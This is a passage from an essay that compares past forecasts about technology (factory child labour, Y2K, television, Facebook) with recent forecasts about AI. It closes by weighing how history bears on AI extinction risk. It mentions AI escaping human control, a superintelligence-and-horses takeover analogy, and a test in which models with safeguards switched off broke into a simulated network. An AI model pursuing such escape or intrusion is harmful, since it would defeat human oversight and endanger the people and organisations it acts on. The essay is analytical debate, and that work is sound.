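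Even after adopting a technology, an organisation often has to rebuild around it before its effects appear, as factories did after the dynamo, and owners put this off while the old plant still works. Forecasters who start counting from the invention miss both this delay and the delay in adoption. A family could use a television without reorganising anything, which is probably one reason its effects on voting appeared so quickly.

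### Why the size was wrong

Critics overestimated job losses partly because they could list the tasks a machine would take over, but not the new tasks people would later invent. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used American data to estimate both effects. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. The critics of the 1960s were therefore writing when the two effects nearly cancelled out. Critics in the 1990s had a better case, although employment still grew in that period because the economy did.

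Forecasters also tend to overlook how people change their habits around a new machine. If a washing machine halves the work of each wash but the family washes twice as often, the time spent stays the same. Edison's promise about housework went unmet for roughly this reason. Adaptation can also reduce harm. Most of the loneliness that researchers found among new internet users in Pittsburgh had disappeared three years after those users first went online.

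An average can hide large losses for a small group. Suppose a machine cuts the incomes of 2% of workers by 40% and raises everyone else's by 2%. Average income then rises by about 1.2%. An enthusiast who forecast a gain is right about the average, and a critic who forecast ruin is right about the 2%. Each goes wrong by assuming that what happens to one group happens to everyone. The Yorkshire petitioners of 1786 inferred from the loss of their own work that the whole district would decline, while the Leeds merchants assumed that growing trade would soon take care of the croppers.

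Critics and enthusiasts also wrongly reasoned from a single cause. Television accounted for about half of the fall in midterm turnout outside the American South, so blaming it for the whole fall would overstate its effect by a factor of two. On Braghieri's strongest assumptions, Facebook accounted for about a quarter of the rise in severe depression among American students, so blaming it for the whole rise would overstate its effect by a factor of four. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* explains that most scholars reject the idea that technology is an independent force acting on people, and study how society shapes it. Taken too far, that view would mean that technology itself makes no difference, but the television and Facebook studies show that it does.

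### Warnings that people acted on

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the record looks the same as after a false alarm, and those who gave the warning have a reason to say the danger was real. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from a place that ignored the warning, or a test of what would have happened if people had ignored it.

Britain acted slowly on warnings about factory work. Critics described children as young as five or six working 12 to 16 hours a day in the mills, according to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle. Optimists such as Ure replied that the work was easy and that families needed the money. After the Reform Act of 1832, the campaign's leader, Michael Sadler, lost his seat in Parliament and Lord Ashley took over. Opponents then tried to sidetrack Ashley's bill by demanding a royal commission, according to EBSCO's *Factory Act*. The commission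 toured the country in the spring of 1833, and later that year Parliament passed a law providing for paid inspectors.

Inspectors began enforcing the law only after an 1835 count of factory workers, according to Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980). That count found 56,000 children under 13 in textile factories, and by 1838 the inspectors reported only 33,000. Nardinelli argued that the decline, which looks like an immediate effect of the law, had started before it, as machines improved.

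*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) casts doubt on both views. The study matched the records of two large cotton firms with the 1851 census and found that the census had missed about a third of the children who worked there. After correcting for this, it estimated that between 58,000 and 72,000 children under 13 still worked in textiles in 1851. At the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22% in 1841, then fell to 11.5% by 1844. The number of children employed there then hardly changed until 1860. The two firms were unusually large and could afford to run schools, so smaller mills may have dropped child workers sooner. The estimate for 1851 may also include some children who worked outside factories.

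The law probably reduced the hours children worked more than the number of children working. From 1844, those aged 8 to 12 could usually work no more than six and a half hours a day and had to attend school for three. The school registers that You and Tertzakian used exist because the mills followed this system. So the critics' warning helped prevent some of what they had predicted, at least in the textile factories that the law covered. Most working children had jobs elsewhere, and cotton employed only about one in ten of those aged 8 to 12.

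The same defence might apply to Engels, who forecast a revolution unless the middle class changed its ways. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 and limited women and children to ten hours' work a day in 1847, before the revolution was due. It can't have been responding to his book, which wasn't translated into English until 1885, as Engels wrote in 1892, but it could have been responding to others who raised the same grievances. Nobody knows whether England would otherwise have had a revolution, and the steady rise in wages from the 1830s is another good explanation for why it didn't.

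### The year-2000 repairs

The best-documented case is the more recent year 2000 computer problem. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage space by recording years with two digits, so many computers might read 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a US Senate committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or cause a world recession (FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*). In early 1999 the committee dismissed talk of the death of civilisation but called the problem "very real" and wrote that people had to do more "to avert serious disruptions", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*. The committee was forecasting serious disruptions if people did not do more, and by the end of the year governments and companies had done much of the necessary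 work. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion.

Very little went wrong, and people have disagreed ever since about the reason. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, defends the repairs. His *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) lists failures that engineers found by moving clocks forward. In 1998 the computers at a Swedish nuclear plant failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory the security system would let nobody in or out. The British army's Rapier missiles would not have fired.

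Some failures still occurred. A computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. If that could happen after years of repairs, something serious would probably have happened without them.

The Australian economist John Quiggin forecast in 1999 that the Y2K bug would cause few problems. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on preparing for it was wasted. His best evidence is Italy, where the official body for the problem first met in February 1999 and repairs covered only critical systems. Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away, but Italy had hardly any trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools elsewhere that had done nothing. Quiggin also pointed out that consultants had expected 35% of failures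 to occur during 1999, when many organisations began their financial year 2000. That would mean about twice as many in 2000, but no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so the same ratio implied no critical failures in 2000.

That calculation is less decisive than it looks, because many critical systems had already undergone repairs by 1999. The comparison with Italy has weaknesses too. Thomas reports that Italy spent about $97 per telephone line on the problem in 1999, against $195 in the United States, so it did a fair amount. Countries that started late could also use software that suppliers had already corrected, and better tools cut the cost of fixing each line of code from one or two dollars to a few cents. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, adds that many countries turned their computers' clocks back, which only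 postponed the problem. Quiggin replies that if borrowing other people's work was enough for Italy, it would have been enough for Australia. That is fair, but somebody had to do the work before either country could borrow it.

The strongest evidence against the Y2K alarmists comes from the committee, which thought the spending was justified. In late 1998, people expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machines such as lifts and pumps to fail. Tests a year later found a rate of 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Fear of those chips had driven the predictions of collapse, so the repairs can't be credited with preventing one.

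Quiggin and Thomas disagree more about what happened than about what was needed. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed vigorous repair, but objects to checking everything else, including microwave ovens, when most users could have fixed faults as they appeared. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. On the evidence, the warning prompted repairs that prevented failures in large systems such as payrolls, banks and air traffic control, but was a false alarm for most everyday devices. Nobody knows how much was spent on each, because no government seriously evaluated the spending. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

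Incentives helped to keep it that way. Quiggin explains that a manager who recommended checking everything could claim success if nothing failed, while one who recommended waiting risked a lawsuit if anything did. Many warnings about technology create similar incentives. A critic who says that action prevented the harm should be able to point to evidence like the Swedish reactor test.

### Collingridge's dilemma

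Warnings about a technology are most useful early, when they are hardest to check. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is so much a part of society that change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks* in the UCLA Law Review, is that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and those who benefit from it then resist attempts to control it.

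The two problems occur together because adoption follows an S-shaped curve. When only 5% of people use a technology, its effect on a whole country is hard to measure. At 50% the effect is much easier to measure, but acting on it would require half the country to change its habits. Facebook reached American colleges in 2004, and the best study of its effects on students' mental health came out in 2022, when more than half the world had social media accounts.

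The year-2000 problem fits the dilemma well. Alan Greenspan, who wrote programs with two-digit years before he ran the Federal Reserve, told Congress it had never occurred to him that they would last more than a few years. Four-digit years would have been cheap to adopt at the start, but by the late 1990s the repair was very expensive.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong, though. Winner and Agre forecast surveillance years before most people were online, and programmers were discussing the date problem in the 1980s. Some people foresaw the effects, but at the time it was hard to tell them apart from the critics who were wrong, who were just as numerous in the table above. The second half is also too strong if it means that late control fails. Parliament limited children's hours in an industry that was already 60 years old, and Congress broke up most of the electricity holding companies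 in 1935.

Collingridge doubted that better prediction was the solution. He wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct later at low cost, and to keep looking for signs of error. Programmers fixing the Y2K problem often did the opposite, keeping two-digit years and having computers read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, because this was cheaper than rewriting every date. Thomas warned in 2017 that nobody knew how many of these systems were still running and would fail when their range of years ran out.

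## Warnings and forecasts about AI that have already come due

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often have short deadlines, so some can already be checked. The cases below are well known and had different outcomes, so they are useful for comparing kinds of mistakes but not for estimating how often such forecasts are right.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story quotes him as adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two need to be judged separately.

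The prediction about the device has held up fairly well. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, though this took about ten years rather than five.

The advice to stop training radiologists assumed that hospitals would soon need fewer of them, but they have needed more. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by 26% over the next 30 years (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). American hospitals take on more than a thousand radiology trainees a year, and training takes about five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed the advice, they would now be short of at least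 5,000 radiologists out of roughly 37,000.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). That is a fair defence of his forecast about image analysis, but he has so far been wrong about the direction of radiologists' jobs. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out biopsies, and doctors may order more scans when reading them gets quicker. Like many people who quoted Frey and Osborne's 47%, Hinton was too quick to infer what employers would do with a machine from what it could do.

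### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it, but held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, a stronger claim than the company had made.

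OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full one in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy that August, and little harm followed from either release, so the delay probably prevented very little. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse, though they became common only with much better programs. By 2025 the company NewsGuard had counted more than a thousand news sites written mostly by AI.

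The next big fear was of deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI. Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Biden won the primary easily, and regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million.

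Later studies found that AI had little effect on elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified AI-enabled interference in only 19 of 112 national elections in 2023 and 2024, and found no clear sign that it had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated, though the company had an interest in reporting a low figure.

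For 2024, the evidence is against the warning that deepfakes would swing elections. It doesn't rule out a small effect in a very close race, because nobody can observe how the same election would have gone without the fakes. It also doesn't show that better tools will be equally harmless.

### Entry-level office jobs

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He also described a possible future in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year" and a fifth of people have no job, which makes him both a critic and an enthusiast. The forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so only its first few months have passed.

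American unemployment was a little over 4% when he spoke, and would have to more than double to reach even the lower figure. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not materially raised unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

The evidence on young workers is more mixed. Using payroll records up to September 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The fall was concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it. If AI caused all of it, that would be about a third of the loss Amodei warned of, and only in the most exposed occupations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which hurt hiring at technology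 firms, but the result holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave those firms out and allow for shocks to each employer.

A different measure, unemployment, shows no damage. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. It did not spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. These findings did not change when they added people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

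Both results could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job but finds work in a shop is missing from the first set of figures but counted as employed in the second. Young women who would have become telephone operators also found other work, in jobs of about the same quality, but it is not yet known whether today's graduates have. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than unemployment. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expect the largest technology companies to keep hiring few beginners.

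A narrower warning has already proved wrong. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried in 2026 that the year's graduates could face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years", even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu quote him at the start of their study, which found no such rise.

### Cyberattacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both cyberattacks and the defences against them. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

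The warning still looked premature in late September, when software makers had issued security fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026)). On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026)). The agency added that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of what it had seen.

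The Five Eyes were therefore right about the direction and, so far, the timing. The scale is unknown, because the agency gave no figure and some of these attackers would have struck without AI. The record number of fixes may also have prevented some attacks, which would mean the warning helped prevent part of what it predicted.

The models' hacking ability in tests has advanced faster than their use in real attacks. On 1 December, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start.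 The result therefore shows that a forecast about capability came true early, but it is only indirect evidence about harm to real companies.

The institute's own chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Newer models have since exceeded the second estimate too.

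### What the enthusiasts promised

AI enthusiasts have usually expected advances too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion 39 years later. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million driverless taxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla started carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a handful of cars in one city and an employee in each.

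Two recent forecasts about programming missed by less. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that worked as a mid-level engineer. But in April 2026 the best model could finish software tasks four times out of five only if they took an expert about an hour and a half or less. A mid-level engineer's projects last days or weeks. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That October, Google said AI was writing nearly half of its code.

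The annual State of AI Report scores its own predictions, which are mostly about the industry. It counts 31 hits, eight partial hits and 20 misses among its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, or 59% if partial hits count as half. Its ten predictions from 2025 score 45% by the same rule. The forecasters graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, though most of the events they predicted were unlikely in any given year.

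### Expert panels and the dates AI reached its milestones

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have often been wrong in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI and other global risks. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions.

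In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three standard AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. The same advance in language models drove all four results, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

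Later forecasts over shorter periods did better. The table compares some of them with the outcomes. The 2025 figures come from a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research group, helped to analyse the survey. The 2026 figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
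|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad (forecast in 2022) | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved by end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real programming faults fixed by end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks done by end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Security competition tasks solved by end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Longest software task done reliably by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

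Recent panels have tended to predict milestones too late, whereas the futurists Mullins studied probably predicted them too early more often than too late. Part of this difference may not be real, because a list of milestones already reached leaves out any that are overdue. The three benchmark questions in the 2022 study avoid this problem because the institute fixed the date before anyone knew the scores. The forecasters were still too pessimistic on those questions.

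The forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated carbon removal, so they were not cautious about all technology. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Carbon removal needed factories and customers, while AI programs improve whenever companies spend more on training them. Individual forecasters in the study also did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

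The effects of AI were harder to forecast than its benchmark scores, as Wise would have expected. The 421 forecasters were close on most of the 2025 benchmarks, but they expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

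### The score

| Forecast | Due | Direction | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warnings** | | | | |
| Hinton: AI replaces radiologists | 2021 to 2026 | Right for reading images, wrong so far for jobs | About right for images at ten years | Wrong for jobs |
| OpenAI: people misuse GPT-2 | No date | Right, but with later programs | Several years early | Far too high for GPT-2 |
| Deepfakes swing elections | 2024 | Wrong on present evidence | Wrong | Far too high |
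| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs go | 2026 to 2030 | Partly right so far | Open | Open |
| Fink: unusually high graduate unemployment | Summer 2026 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Five Eyes: AI transforms cyberattacks | Within months of June 2026 | Right | Right so far | Open |
| **Promises** | | | | |
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1968 | Right | 29 years early | Right |
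| Musk: a million driverless taxis | 2020 | Right | At least five years early | Far too high |
| Zuckerberg: AI works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Right | Early | Open |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Right | Early for the industry | Too high at the deadline |

None of these cases tests the warning that AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. One indirect test is to see whether people who have forecast well so far are more or less worried about that danger than others. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its 2022 participants and found correlations close to zero between their accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

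## How far the historical record should change a judgement about AI risk

Most warnings about AI cannot be checked yet, so people judge them partly by how earlier warnings about technology turned out. Doubters and believers both appeal to history, and these appeals need testing.

### The argument from past false alarms

Andreessen claims that every important technology sets off a panic. If he is right, people would be alarmed about AI even if it were harmless, so their alarm is no reason to think it dangerous. His best evidence is about jobs. Commentators and executives forecast mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He writes that people insisted every time that this time was different.

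The Cato Institute, an American libertarian research organisation, published another version of the argument in November 2026. The title of Schlott's article includes the claim "Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". This is harder to refute than Andreessen's claim because it is about outcomes. Someone could accept that the weavers were ruined and still hold that machines did more good than harm. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, also for Cato, adds that people found ways to deal with past concerns without shutting down innovation.

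In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) conclude that the run of failed warnings about technology weakening people's minds "should lower the prior", meaning the probability a person gives to a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and people later had similar fears about the printing press, the telephone and the internet. But printing spread knowledge, and the calculator raised the standard that mathematicians had to meet. Kallel and El Louadi add that these failures don't prove the latest alarm false.

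### Were the earlier alarms false?

Cars, which are on Andreessen's list of technologies that set off a panic, killed 39,254 Americans in 2024 and have killed about four million since 1899, according to Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*. Wittasek recalls that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to ask his students whether they would accept a gift from an evil god that made everyone's life easier but killed a thousand young people every year. Nearly all refused. He then asked how the car was any different, when around 1985 it was killing about 55,000 Americans a year. Most people would still keep their cars, but a critic who warned that cars would kill a great many people was right.

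Andreessen takes his history from the Pessimists Archive, which its author, Anslow, describes as a project about "hysteria, technophobia, and moral panic". Its subjects include a campaign against manufactured ice and a surgeon general's warning that Pac-Man could make children violent. A collection like this shows that foolish alarms happen, but not how common they are. Alarms did better in less selective samples. In one, covering technologies from factory machines to social media, critics made 21 checkable claims about the direction of a technology's effects. Seven were right, seven partly right and seven wrong. Mazur judged 58% of the health alarms in his sample valid.

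Fears about a technology's effect on people's minds are harder to check, because nobody tested Athenian memories before and after people learned to write. Kallel and El Louadi say that writing moved memory outside the head and extended it. They seem to accept the part of Socrates' forecast that said people would memorise less, and to dispute only that this left them worse off. A reader commenting on the news site Transformer makes a related point, that people accept an old technology because they grew up with it, not because anybody decided it was a good idea. That is a reasonable doubt about writing, but it is unfair to technologies whose effects researchers have measured.

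The argument works best for mass unemployment, where every forecast whose date has passed has failed, so a low starting probability for the next one is reasonable. But forecasts of surveillance or the ruin of particular trades have often come true.

### Which past cases does AI resemble?

Using a historical record as a base rate requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. Most critics of earlier technologies forecast slow social harm, such as workers losing a trade or neighbours no longer meeting. None of the 21 claims was that a machine would kill everyone, which some people now say AI will do, so the critics' record is a poor guide to whether those people are right.

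Past forecasts of sudden catastrophe did badly, including the age of famine that CSIS cites, Engels's revolution and the predictions of collapse in the year 2000. A passage reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project concludes that "the tech apocalypse never arrives", citing a 2000 *Wired* article called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". But Bill Joy, the computer scientist who wrote that article, was worried about machines that he expected to match the computing power of the human brain around 2030, so it is too early to count him as wrong. The other failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date for a disaster, but they are weaker evidence about AI itself, since none of those forecasts was about a machine that could act on its own.

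Other writers have chosen different comparisons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* uses nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as analogues. Matthew Lowenstein, in a paper presented at the Hoover Institution, compares humans under a superintelligent AI with horses under humans. He argues that neither trade with such systems nor competition among them would reliably protect people. Horses did useful work for owners who competed with one another, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about three million in 1960.

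Someone who compares AI to electricity will expect people to adapt, and someone who compares people to horses will expect the worst. Counting cases can't settle which comparison is right, because the disagreement is about what kind of thing AI will be. Koçak, Puranam and Truong found the same split in *Why They Disagree* (2026), which used language models to break down arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI could cause human extinction. The two sides mostly disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts.

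Two of those guests disagreed about history. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, responded to the same worry by saying that people can recover from a failure of cybersecurity but would get no second chance after extinction. LeCun is mostly right about the past. Engineers improved insulation after the early electrocutions, and Parliament sent inspectors into the mills. But people usually acted after somebody had been hurt. The year-2000 repairs came before the harm, but engineers could rehearse that failure by moving a clock forward. LeCun's evidence is therefore useful mainly if AI's dangers first appear as small failures that people can recover from.

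### Three assumptions about technological change

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that many disagreements about AI are really disagreements about history. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human abilities and remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. Both must answer three questions that science can't yet settle:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it if it did
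- how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology
- whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall

Forecasters on both sides have relied too heavily on extrapolating past trends. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at about 72%. Use is now about 92% in the United States.

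Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists carry the heavier burden, because they have to defend a particular answer to all three questions. That was a fair judgement in January 2025, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad six months later, which makes the first question less of an obstacle. The burden is also lighter for someone who is only giving a warning. If they give each of the three assumptions an even chance, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is one in eight, which is too high to ignore. But this is only the chance of a transformation, and Fisher and Severini deliberately leave aside whether it would be harmful.

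They also warn against leaving the question to AI experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his dates for human-level AI on surveys of experts. In one, only 31% of those invited replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. The belief that such AI is inevitable may also help bring it about, since companies and governments that hold it will race to build it first.

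### What survivors can't record

No history book could record that a warning of human extinction came true, because nobody would be left to write it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation develops ten new technologies, and each time somebody warns that the latest one will kill everyone. If all ten are harmless, historians will later count ten false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the civilisation has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and if it does, its historians will also count ten false alarms.

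Some philosophers think the historians should count their own survival as evidence, in which case ten escapes favour the harmless kind of world by about 2.9 to 1 (1 divided by 0.35). Others think the escapes are no evidence, because the historians could never have observed anything else. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Even if survival counts as evidence, ten escapes can't rule out small risks, because about 90% of worlds would survive all ten technologies if each had a 1% chance of killing everyone.

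The objection that nobody would be left to record a catastrophe applies only to warnings of total extinction. People would remember a machine that killed a tenth of humanity, or one that took control and left them alive. They also remember near misses, such as the night in September 1983 when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. No new technology has yet killed a large share of humanity, which is evidence against the view that such disasters are common.

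### The argument that people ignored true warnings

The opposite argument starts from the European Environment Agency's cases, in which people who could have acted early on a danger did not, and others became ill or died as a result. Collingridge's dilemma strengthens this argument, since a technology is easiest to change before its harms are obvious. On this view, waiting for proof about AI would repeat the same mistake.

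This argument has the same weakness as Andreessen's, because the agency chose cases of neglect and left out precautions that worked. Hansen and Tickner's narrow count of false alarms doesn't fix this.

People usually responded to the critics who turned out to be right, though often late or only in part. Parliament limited children's hours in the mills, Congress broke up most of the electricity holding companies, and programmers repaired the Year 2000 date problem before the deadline. The warnings that people ignored were mostly about chemicals and other health hazards, which are no more like a runaway AI than the telephone is.

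Acting on every warning would also have done harm. Parliament could have satisfied the Yorkshire petitioners of 1786 by banning scribbling machines, but if Ricardo was right, capital would then have gone abroad. A true warning can lead to a bad law. Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis partly to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says those banks are now much larger.

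*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) draws the opposite lesson, that governments should put off new laws on generative AI until the "hysteria" fades. That is a poor rule for choosing when to act, because in Orben's cycle the worry fades when people lose interest rather than when they have an answer, and by then the technology is harder to change.

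### When the people who build it give the warning

Past promises about new technologies often came from people with something to sell, such as Sarnoff and Edison, while most of the warnings came from outsiders. Many of the warnings about AI come from the people building it. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) describes calling Dario Amodei, his fellow founder at Anthropic, to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right". He also wrote that the company's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool.

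One reading is that these people know the most about the systems. Mazur found that alarms from ordinary scientific research were true more often than other alarms, which gives this some support, but Wise found that expertise did little to improve forecasts of technology. In 1942, physicists working towards the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for AI.

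The other reading of the industry's warnings is that they are self-interested. Andreessen says that some executives want regulation because it would protect them from new competitors, and that others exaggerate the danger to make their own work sound important. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call the warnings an inverted moral panic. Panics usually start with outsiders who condemn a group, but here the companies themselves spread the fear. Their claim that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is also powerful and valuable. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill us.

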